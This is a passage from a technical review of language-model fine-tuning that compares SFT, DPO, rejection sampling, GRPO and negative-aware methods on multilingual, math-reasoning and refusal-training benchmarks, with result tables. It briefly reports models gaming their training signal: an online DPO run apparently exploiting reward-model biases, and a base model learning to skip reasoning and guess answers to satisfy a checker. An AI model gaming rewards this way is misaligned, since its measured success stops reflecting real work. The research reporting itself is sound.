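In the runs that trained EuroLLM-9B on all languages together, DPO on the model's own pairs finished 6.7 points ahead of SFT on the dataset's answers. SFT on the model's own best answers closed 6.3 points of that gap, recovering everything that SFT on the dataset had lost. In the runs that trained on each language separately, it closed about three-fifths of the gap and recovered about 70% of the loss. It did not improve on the starting model on average in either case. For the smaller Aya model, SFT on the model's own best answers recovered almost nothing, and in the separate-language runs it did worse than SFT on the dataset.

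The Aya result is suspicious, because a model should lose little by training on text it already finds likely. The researchers sampled Aya's answers at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps them close to the model's most probable text. The seven-point loss therefore probably comes from the training settings. SFT ran at 40 times DPO's learning rate and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama on its own most probable answers, it lost only 1.2 points. A fair estimate of how much SFT can recover would need a search over learning rates, which *CROCO* does not report.

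Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs the model's own answers, since DPO on Aya's answers gained at most 1.7 points in any language. The averages support a weaker conclusion. When EuroLLM trained on all languages together, switching from its own pairs to Aya's lowered the average by 0.2 points with DPO and 6.8 points with SFT. DPO tolerated the weaker model's answers because it learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, as in the delta-learning experiments, while SFT copied their faults. The experiment also can't separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of their quality, because Aya was both a different model and a worse one.

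The open-ended tests favour DPO more clearly. With one AI judge, DPO on the model's own pairs beat EuroLLM-9B in 54% to 58% of length-corrected comparisons, depending on the language. In Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, it also did better against the starting model than either kind of SFT. A second judge's ratings also showed that DPO improved EuroLLM, but by less, and they put the trained Aya model below the original in English and Danish.

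Refreshing the preference pairs during training (online DPO) gave no benefit in *CROCO*. On Danish, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the online model learned to exploit the reward model's biases. They also cite a proof by Pan and colleagues (2025) that online DPO reduces to SFT on the chosen answers. They call the result suggestive because the online run used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64 and covered only one language.

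Self-distillation is another way to use the model's own answers in SFT. The model writes an answer, and a second copy of the model, which also sees helpful material such as a worked solution, supplies target probabilities for each token. Training then moves the first copy towards those targets. This method needs no preference pairs, and it can correct individual tokens in the model's answer, which selecting the best of 64 answers cannot do. Zhang and colleagues, whose own experiments showed that forgetting is a weakness of SFT, cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) for evidence that self-distillation lets a model learn new material without forgetting what it knew. *CROCO* does not compare self-distillation with DPO.

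## On reasoning tasks, is it enough to train on correct answers?

Training only on correct answers gives a model most of the improvement on mathematics that reinforcement learning does, from about three-quarters to nearly all of it in the two main comparisons. The rest comes from also training on wrong answers, which seems to help more late in training, for models that have already learned from a stronger model's solutions, and when a user can sample many answers to each question. Training on wrong answers alone matches full reinforcement learning in some experiments and damages the model in others.

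Reasoning tasks suit this comparison because a program can check a mathematical answer against a reference or run code against tests. This right-or-wrong result replaces a reward model, whose errors could otherwise distort the comparison.

### How each method weights eight answers

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that compares answers within a group, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and a share $\hat r$ of correct answers, the weights are

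$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat r}{\hat r}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat r}{1-\hat r}}$$

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, derive this form. Here $\hat r = 0.25$, so a correct answer gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.

| Correct answers out of 8 | RFT: correct, wrong | GRPO: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no training | 0 for all |
| 1 | 1, 0 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | +1.73, −0.58 |
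| 7 | 1, 0 | +0.38, −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 for all | 0 for all |

RFT trains most on questions the model already solves, because they supply the most correct answers. GRPO learns nothing from questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers per question and got both right and wrong answers for only 46.9% of the questions in one common dataset and 27.1% in another.

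The two methods are more similar than their weights suggest. When the model writes all the answers to a question itself, the contributions of correct and wrong answers to the average log-probability gradient cancel, just as those of chosen and rejected answers did in the previous section. On average, raising the probability of correct answers therefore updates the model in the same direction as lowering the probability of wrong ones. RFT, GRPO and training only to lower the probability of wrong answers all share this direction on a given question, but differ in how strongly they weight the question.

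As before, this holds only for fresh samples. It also fails if the trainer divides each answer's loss by its length, since wrong answers tend to be longer.

The methods also differ in sampling noise. Let $r_q$ be the model's true success rate on a question. If the individual gradients are about equally large, the noise grows with the average squared weight, which is $r_q$ for training on correct answers alone (RFT), $1-r_q$ for training on wrong answers alone, and $r_q(1-r_q)$ with the average reward subtracted. These are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.19 when $r_q = 1/4$, and 0.88, 0.13 and 0.11 when $r_q = 7/8$. Training on correct answers alone should therefore be noisy on questions the model mostly solves, and training on wrong answers alone on questions it mostly fails.

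### Two directions for the same divergence

RFT and reinforcement learning also have nearly the same target, the starting model's distribution restricted to correct answers, but they minimize KL divergence from it in opposite directions. RFT's maximum-likelihood training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+ \| \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^+$ is the distribution of correct answers. This heavily penalizes a model for giving a correct answer too little probability. The penalized objective of RLHF minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. This heavily penalizes a model for producing wrong answers.

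Suppose the starting model gives two different correct answers with probabilities 0.16 and 0.04 and a wrong one with 0.80. RFT's target probabilities for these answers are then 0.80, 0.20 and 0, respectively. The table compares two possible trained models, with $\beta = 0.1$ for reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer | Divergence for RFT | Divergence for RL |
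|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Varied but often wrong | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.59 |

RFT's loss favours the varied model, while reinforcement learning strongly favours the accurate one, which suggests that RFT should preserve variety better. Experiments with repeated rounds of RFT found the opposite. The example assumes unlimited samples from a fixed starting model, but in practice RFT trains on only a few correct answers per question and then samples again from the changed model. If the first sample misses a correct method, that method becomes rarer in the second, which probably explains much of the discrepancy.

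### Rejection sampling against PPO and GRPO

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison. Its main baseline is RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which repeats RFT in rounds. In each round, the current model writes four answers to each of 1,024 math questions, a checker removes the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest.

RAFT++ adds two techniques from PPO to RAFT but still ignores wrong answers. During a round, the model drifts away from the version that wrote the answers. RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by its current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. It also stops raising a token's probability once that ratio passes a cap.

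The other methods train on both correct and wrong answers. Reinforce is the simplest policy-gradient method, here with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Reinforce-Rej is the same method but leaves out every question whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
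|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 48.8 | – |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

On the Qwen model, plain RAFT gained 28.7 points to GRPO's 32.7 and nearly matched PPO. RAFT++ finished 0.2 points behind GRPO. On the Llama model, Reinforce did worse than RAFT, so using wrong answers crudely can be worse than discarding them. Xiong and colleagues tuned the settings of every method, but the DPO run used a different codebase. The table also doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so gaps of less than a point are weak evidence that one method is better.

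Without the cap on the probability ratio, RAFT++ did worse than plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues suspect that extreme ratios are rare but harm training a lot.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. During this time, the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster under RAFT++. When entropy is low, repeated attempts look alike, and Xiong and colleagues argue that the model stopped finding new ways to solve problems. To test this, they raised the cap to 1.28 on the Llama model, which let training increase the probability of unlikely tokens further. Entropy stayed higher and later results improved without any wrong answers in the training data, so part of RAFT++'s late weakness came from its settings.

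### What GRPO gains by dropping questions

Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO beats plain Reinforce, using the Llama model and measuring accuracy on the training questions. Removing questions with no correct answer produced the largest improvement. Removing questions with only correct answers did little by itself. Removing both kinds helped slightly more than removing only those with no correct answer, and kept entropy steadier. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing.

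The cancellation described above may explain this. When the model nearly always fails on a question, every answer gets a weight of −1 and the average gradient is close to zero, so the update is almost entirely noise. In that case GRPO's weights are all zero, so the question has no effect on the update.

One variant in the ablation doesn't fit this explanation. It subtracted each question's average reward, which also gives zero weight to questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, yet it failed to improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. The zero-weight questions may still have counted when the trainer averaged the loss, or the raw ±1 rewards may have suited the remaining questions better. Either way, filtering only partly explains GRPO's lead over Reinforce. Because RAFT never trains on questions without correct answers, the ablation doesn't show what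 wrong answers would add to it.

### Learning from wrong answers by maximum likelihood

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) trains on wrong answers without an unlikelihood term. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the model's distribution is a mixture of its right and wrong answers, so a better estimate of one part also gives a better estimate of the other.

1. The model, with probabilities $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes several answers to each question. A checker marks them, and the share of correct ones gives $r_q$.
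2. The old distribution splits into two parts, $\pi_{\text{old}} = r_q\,\pi^+ + (1-r_q)\,\pi^-$, where $\pi^+$ covers the correct answers and $\pi^-$ the wrong ones.
3. The trained model $\pi_\theta$ is supposed to become $\pi^+$. Putting it in that place and solving for the other part gives the implicit negative policy:

$$\pi_\theta^-(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) - r_q\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1-r_q}$$

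4. Maximum likelihood raises the probability of correct answers under $\pi_\theta$ and of wrong answers under $\pi_\theta^-$. Raising a wrong answer under $\pi_\theta^-$ lowers it under $\pi_\theta$, because the formula subtracts one from the other.

This needs no second network because the old probabilities are already available from the sampling step. In the three-answer example, suppose the old model gives the correct answer A probability 0.20 and the wrong answers B and C probabilities 0.30 and 0.50, so $r_q = 0.2$. Before training, the implicit negative policy equals the old model. If training moves the model's probabilities to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, the implicit policy becomes 0.15, 0.325 and 0.525. The model is now more accurate, and the implicit policy describes the wrong answers better.

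This loss has a limit that the plain unlikelihood term lacks. The implicit probability of B cannot exceed 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, which it reaches when the model never gives B. With $R = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the weight that lowers B's log-probability is $r_q R/(1-r_q R)$. This weight starts at 0.25 and falls towards zero as B disappears, so training puts less and less pressure on B's probability.

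Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on wrong answers alone reaches $\pi^+$, the same target as RFT, so in theory wrong answers add evidence about that target. The proof covers whole answers, but the practical loss approximates this by applying the formula to each token with the same $r_q$. As a result, a token shared by right and wrong answers, such as one in the restatement of the problem, gets credit and blame in the same proportions as the token where the solution went wrong.

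For the question with two correct answers out of eight, NFT's weights at the start are 1 and −1/3. Multiplying them by a question weight of $\sqrt{(1-r_q)/r_q}$ (1.73 here) gives GRPO's weights, +1.73 and −0.58. The two methods diverge only as the model being trained moves away from the one that wrote the answers. GRPO cuts off the update when the probability ratio leaves a fixed range, while NFT reduces it gradually.

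If a wrong answer instead becomes more likely during training, the formula's penalty grows without limit as $R$ approaches $1/r_q$. Chen and colleagues cap the penalty to prevent this, and harsher settings gave worse results.

### How NFT compares with RFT and reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics questions, sampling 16 answers to each of 512 questions per round. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that filters out questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, and allows larger probability increases for unlikely tokens. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

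| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| RFT | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO, repeated on fresh answers | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

RFT achieved 83% of NFT's gain on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one, and RFT's deficit grew from 3.4 to 6.4 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models already remember enough to solve most problems, so learning from mistakes becomes the bottleneck. These two models can't establish that trend, because they come from different families and only the 7B model had specialized in mathematics.

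The comparison also favored NFT because it gave more weight to hard questions, while the RFT baseline weighted all questions equally. Chen and colleagues found that extra weight on hard questions improved results, so some of NFT's lead comes from this weighting rather than from training on wrong answers. The DPO baseline was a version of DPO generalized to many answers per question, and it was unstable until they added an SFT term.

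Entropy again fell under RFT and rose under NFT and DAPO. The RFT code was the NFT code with the negative half turned off, so it also skipped questions with only correct answers. Noise from those questions therefore can't be the only reason that training on correct answers narrows a model.

### Training on wrong answers alone

If updates from wrong answers and correct answers move the model in the same direction on average, training on wrong answers alone should also work. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 7,500 mathematics problems. One run updated the model only on its correct answers, and another only on its wrong ones.

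Their main measure was Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. It can rank two models differently depending on $k$. A model that always solves one of two problems and never the other scores 50% for every $k$. A model that solves each problem in 40% of attempts scores 40% with one attempt and 98% with eight. The table gives Pass@1 and Pass@256 in percent.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
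|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

With one attempt, every kind of training helped and the differences were small. With 256 attempts, training on correct answers alone left the model worse than before, while training on wrong answers alone preserved its range. The MATH result is stronger evidence because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 50.0 is a single problem.

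Entropy followed the same order. It stayed near its original level with wrong answers only, collapsed with correct answers only, and fell moderately with PPO and GRPO. Zhu and colleagues explain that a negative update shifts probability towards alternatives that were already likely. Lowering the probability of an answer the model gives often therefore flattens the distribution, while lowering that of a rare answer sharpens it. They also point out that negative updates stop once the model stops making mistakes, so it doesn't overfit to questions it has mastered.

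A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that reasoning switched off to see whether it would recover its hidden ability. Trained only on wrong answers, it reached 94.0% on MATH with one attempt, compared with 94.5% with reasoning switched on. Training only on correct answers brought no improvement. This shows that negative updates can bring out a skill a model already has, which is easier than teaching a new one.

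Zhu and colleagues then trained on both correct and incorrect answers, giving the correct ones a tenth of their usual weight. The resulting model matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and scored 96.7% with 256 attempts.

### Experiments that find both kinds necessary

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the one-sided training on three models and compared it with DAPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either kind of answer alone, though less than with both. The other two models did not.

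When trained only on correct answers, Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model that had only been pretrained, learned to skip the reasoning and guess the final result. Its reward fell sharply, then recovered as guessing succeeded. The checker scores a lucky correct answer the same as a reasoned one, and shorter answers have less room for mistakes. When the same model trained only on wrong answers, its reward fluctuated without progress, and it eventually produced garbled text. Each update moved probability away from likely tokens and partly onto irrelevant ones, and the data contained no correct answers to counteract this.

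The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned long reasoning through SFT on solutions from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Training it with only correct or only wrong answers made it worse, and the damage grew with more training. Using only wrong answers still preserved performance on new problems better than using only correct ones, even where it led to worse results on the training questions.

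Mu and colleagues trained the same distilled 7B model and a 1.5B version, and found that training on wrong answers alone worked about as well as training on both correct and wrong answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. The unfamiliar benchmarks include science questions and Chinese entrance-exam problems, and the noisy tests add many distracting examples to the prompt.

| Training | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: unfamiliar | 1.5B: noisy | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: unfamiliar | 7B: noisy |
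|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 55.3 | 59.8 | 42.6 |
| Both kinds | 36.4 | 44.9 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 64.7 | 44.4 |
| Wrong only | 35.0 | 46.1 | 45.4 | 54.9 | 64.7 | 45.6 |
| Correct only | 34.0 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 49.2 | 61.3 | 42.7 |

The published average for the 7B model on noisy prompts covers only the two AIME tests, so the last column here averages all four noisy tests, as it does for the smaller model.

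Mu and colleagues conclude that training on correct answers helps a model fit its training data and training on wrong answers helps it generalize. The evidence for generalization is good, since training on wrong answers alone matched or beat the other methods on unfamiliar benchmarks and noisy prompts. The evidence for fit is weaker, since the 7B model trained on correct answers scored 68.8% on the training questions, below the 70.4% it scored before training. The claim about fit rests partly on this model losing fewer points under a limit of 8,192 tokens. But Tang and colleagues found that training on correct answers shortens responses, and shorter responses would lose fewer points under a limit whether or not the model fits the data better.

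### Why the one-sided results disagree

The three studies agree more about training on correct answers alone than about training on wrong answers alone.

| Study and model | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | good first attempt, less variety | close to GRPO, variety preserved |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | no gain | close to GRPO |
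| Tang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | some gain | some gain |
| Tang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | learns to guess | garbled text |
| Tang and colleagues, distilled 7B | worse than before | worse than before |
| Mu and colleagues, distilled 7B | mixed, worse on competition problems | close to both kinds |
| Mu and colleagues, distilled 1.5B | gain | gain, best on new tasks |

The starting model explains part of the pattern, because negative updates rely on the model already having good alternatives. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was pretrained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning, and Qwen3-4B already had a strong reasoning mode. Qwen3-8B-Base had fewer good alternatives, so training it away from wrong answers didn't reliably lead it to right ones.

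That can't explain the conflict over the distilled 7B model, which both Tang's and Mu's groups used. The two groups removed the correct answers at different points. Mu and colleagues computed GRPO's weights from all the answers and then deleted the correct ones, so a wrong answer had a weight of −0.38 on a question with one success in eight and 0 on a question with no successes. Tang and colleagues followed the objective of Zhu and colleagues, in which every wrong answer counts equally. Wrong answers to questions the model could not solve at all would then get full weight, and Xiong and colleagues found those questions the most harmful.

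The number of updates may also matter. Judging by their batch sizes, Tang and colleagues took 16 steps on each batch of answers and Zhu and colleagues took 4. More steps on the same batch move the model further from the one that generated the answers, and a constant negative weight does not shrink as this happens. Tang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which appears in the GRPO objective that Mu and colleagues describe. None of the studies varied these settings one at a time, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

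Tang and colleagues found another source of instability. Training systems usually generate answers with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training on wrong answers widened this gap, and giving them more weight widened it further.

The weighting experiments are easier to reconcile. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues scaled the weight on one kind of answer, correct or wrong, by factors from 0.2 to 5 and found that the ratio mattered more than the absolute weights. Giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best on held-out problems. They also ran Zhu and colleagues' method, which puts much less weight on correct answers, and it beat DAPO by about one point on all three models. Too much weight on wrong answers slowed learning and made responses long.

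They then weighted individual tokens, doubling the weight of those the model had found least likely in correct answers and most likely in wrong ones. The extra weight declined over 200 steps. This beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points on average, but they reported the checkpoint that scored best on the same five benchmarks, which biases the results upward.

Correct answers also seem to help more at the end of training than at the start. Mu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model in three stages with longer and longer answers. Its average over ten tests was 47.5 when it trained on both correct and wrong answers throughout, 49.0 with wrong answers throughout, and 49.6 with wrong answers for two stages followed by both kinds. This conflicts with the RAFT++ result, where training on correct answers worked well in the early rounds. The models' starting points may explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues'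 Qwen model began with 24% accuracy and needed to learn what a good solution looks like, while Mu and colleagues' distilled model already wrote long solutions.

### What long wrong solutions still contain

All the methods so far treat every part of a wrong answer as wrong. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, show how much useful training data this wastes when solutions run to thousands of tokens. They ran SFT on two sets of 19,000 long solutions to the same questions, one with only correct final answers and one with only wrong ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on two mathematics competitions, with the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size in the first row.

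| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 52.8 | 39.4 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | 41.7 | 34.0 |

Training a model to raise the probability of wrong solutions produced about three-quarters of the gain that correct solutions did. The solutions came from an openly available dataset of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so even the failed attempts contained checks, corrections and changes of approach that the smaller model had not learned. A model that already reasons this way would gain much less from them. The result is consistent with the success of negative-only training, which lowers the probability of the model's own mistakes.

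The same paper gives the worst result for RFT. Yang and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and sampled 32 answers to each question. After they dropped questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong, they had 66,208 answers to 2,069 questions, and 14,896 of those answers were wrong. RFT on the correct answers lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 7.5 points, and every method that also used the wrong answers did better. They suspect that the model had already trained on many of the questions. The drop matches what Tang and Mu's groups found when they trained distilled 7B models on correct answers alone.

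To make better use of wrong answers, Yang and colleagues divided each one into steps and had a general language model and a specialized checker judge every step. A step counted as correct only if both models judged it correct. A step that merely continued from an earlier error counted as wrong, but one that fixed the error or tried a new approach could count as correct. Correct steps got a smaller penalty or a reward. For example, with two successes in eight attempts, a token in an incorrect step has a weight of −0.25. For a correct step, multiplying that weight by a coefficient of 0 removes the penalty, and a coefficient of −1 turns it into a reward of +0.25. The method beat RFT, DPO and an offline form of GRPO on mathematics and coding benchmarks. However, the general model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model, so this training used more information than a check of the final answer provides.

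The idea of locating the mistake is older. According to Yang and colleagues, Setlur and others (2024) used DPO with pairs of right and wrong solutions that begin with the same steps, to improve the model's decisions at critical points. DPO ignores the shared steps, so this pairing gives some of the benefit of step labels without a judge for every step, provided that the solutions diverge at the mistake. DPO still penalizes every step after the split, even if the wrong solution partly recovers.

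## For harmlessness, do refusal examples work as well as preference pairs?

SFT on refusals usually reduces harmful answers about as much as preference pairs do, as long as the training data also include harmless prompts with helpful answers. SFT on refusals alone makes a model refuse almost everything. Adding DPO after SFT has made some models refuse fewer harmless requests and others refuse more. In most of these experiments, the DPO model also had more training than the SFT model.

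### The two recipes

To train a model for harmlessness with SFT, developers collect harmful prompts, write a refusal to each and train the model to produce those refusals. A refusal can be a fixed apology or a longer reply that gives reasons and offers something safer. Most developers also include harmless prompts with helpful answers.

In a preference dataset, each harmful prompt has a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. A harmless prompt has a helpful answer as chosen and can have a refusal as rejected. Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *Safer-Instruct*, used both kinds of pair because they expected a model trained only on safety pairs to refuse too many requests. Half of their 9,000 pairs came from ordinary instructions, with the normal answer as chosen and a random safe reply from the safety data as rejected.

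### Why refusal training spreads to harmless prompts

Suppose a model either refuses a prompt, with probability $p$, or complies. Let the log-odds of refusing, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, be $a$ on a harmless prompt and $a+b$ on a harmful one. Then $a$ is the model's overall tendency to refuse, and $b$ is how well it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. With $a=-2$ and $b=3$, the model refuses 12% of harmless prompts and 73% of harmful ones.

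SFT on refusals to harmful prompts raises the sum $a+b$, and the gradient is the same for $a$ and $b$. Once each has risen by 2, the model refuses 99.3% of harmful prompts and 50% of harmless ones. The training loss is almost zero at that point because the data contain no harmless prompts, so refusing them doesn't raise the loss.

Harmless prompts with helpful answers lower $a$. If the data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the first step raises $a$ in proportion to 0.27 − 0.12 = 0.15 and $b$ in proportion to 0.27. Later, when the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts, $a$ starts to fall.

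In DPO, a pair that ranks a refusal above a harmful answer raises $a$ and $b$ equally, and a pair that ranks help above a refusal lowers $a$. All pairs start with the same weight, so a balanced dataset at first raises $b$ without changing $a$. A preference dataset with only harmful prompts would have the same fault as refusal-only SFT, so under either loss it is the harmless half of the data that prevents this fault.

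The two losses do differ on that harmless half. As in the earlier three-answer example, SFT on a helpful answer barely lowers the logit of a refusal the model rarely gives, while DPO lowers that logit by as much as it raises the helpful answer's. In theory, then, pairs that rank a helpful answer above a refusal should reduce over-refusal more directly than helpful examples do.

### Measuring both errors

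A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts means little without its rate on harmless ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) measured both rates for five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. It used AraSafe, a benchmark of 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful human-written Arabic prompts, and an automatic judge decided whether each answer was a refusal.

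Human reviewers checked 300 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 88.7%. On a balanced subset, the judge counted refusals to 16.7% of harmless prompts and 82.0% of harmful ones, while the reviewers counted 23.3% and 76.7%. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

An answer that isn't a refusal can still be safe. In the same sample, 44 answers to harmful prompts were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some unsafe content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

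### Refusal-only and mixed training in Arabic

Zbib and colleagues first trained each of five models on refusals alone, in batches of 32. Before training, the models refused between 8% and 29% of harmless prompts. After 10 steps, or 320 examples, Llama 3 8B and the Arabic-centred models ALLaM and Fanar refused at least 96%. The two Qwen 2.5 models refused more than 80% by step 30.

The estimate of $b$ is the log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt minus the log-odds of refusing a harmless one. After five steps, Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 79.9% to 92.7%, but $b$ rose only from 3.5 to 3.6. ALLaM and Fanar showed the same pattern, so nearly all of the early change was a general increase in refusals, of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

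Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, refused 92.0% of harmful prompts and 18.4% of harmless ones after 10 training steps, about the same as its best result from mixed training, which took longer. Stopping early can therefore replace harmless examples in some models, but the margin for error is small. Five steps later, Qwen refused 38.6% of harmless prompts.

The main experiments mixed refusals with helpful answers to harmless prompts. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

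| Model | Untuned | 30% refusals | 20% refusals | 5% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 28.1 / 94.7 | 25.8 / 94.7 | 17.7 / 92.4 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | – | 13.3 / 86.8 | 8.6 / 79.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 35.9 / 95.5 | 34.9 / 96.2 | 26.1 / 93.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 35.3 / 96.3 | 32.4 / 95.8 | 22.6 / 92.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 30.6 / 96.0 | 27.8 / 95.8 | 18.8 / 92.0 |

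On the four models with a full row, cutting the share of refusals from 30% to 5% lowered over-refusal by 10 to 13 points and refusals of harmful prompts by 2 to 4 points. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful and Qwen 7B receives 100,000 prompts like those in the benchmark. After the change, it would refuse about 11,800 fewer harmless requests and four fewer harmful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm those four answers could cause. The reduction in over-refusal may also be smaller in practice, because everyday harmless prompts are probably easier to recognize than AraSafe's.

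Fanar started with the highest over-refusal rate. Mixed SFT lowered that rate and raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts, but with 5% refusal examples in the mixture, the latter was still well short of 90%. Zbib and colleagues chose 90% as an illustrative target and searched for the best mixture for each model. They warn that the amount of training also varied between mixtures, so the table does not isolate the effect of the ratio.

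### DPO with two kinds of harmless pair

Zbib and colleagues ran DPO on the best SFT version of each model, using 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. For the harmful prompts, the pairs ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. For the harmless prompts, they tried two designs, one that ranked two helpful answers and one that ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. The cells have the same format as before.

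| Model | SFT | DPO, two helpful answers | DPO, help above refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

DPO lowered over-refusal in the Qwen models and raised it in Llama and Fanar. Preference pairs that ranked a helpful answer above a refusal lowered over-refusal by a median of only 0.4 points compared with pairs that ranked two helpful answers. Llama refused more with the helpful-over-refusal pairs.

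This contradicts the simple theory. The most likely reason is that the harmless pairs came from a general preference collection, whose prompts the SFT models probably rarely refused, while many of AraSafe's harmless prompts touch on sensitive subjects. Pairs built from sensitive but harmless prompts would test this explanation.

DPO did little to improve the models' ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. SFT raised the estimate of $b$ in all five models, from a range of 2.0–3.5 to a range of 3.8–4.1. After DPO with help-over-refusal pairs, the estimate was unchanged in Qwen 7B (4.0), slightly higher in Llama (4.0, from 3.8) and lower in ALLaM (3.6, from 4.1) and Qwen 3B (3.3, from 3.8). DPO mostly changed how readily a model refused, which a developer can also do by changing the share of refusals in the SFT data.

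DPO also gave an erratic result with Llama, which refused 74.8% of harmless prompts when its data file listed the harmful pairs first and 29.5% when it listed the harmless pairs first. The training software may have reshuffled both files, so data order does not clearly explain the gap.

### DPO in Hausa

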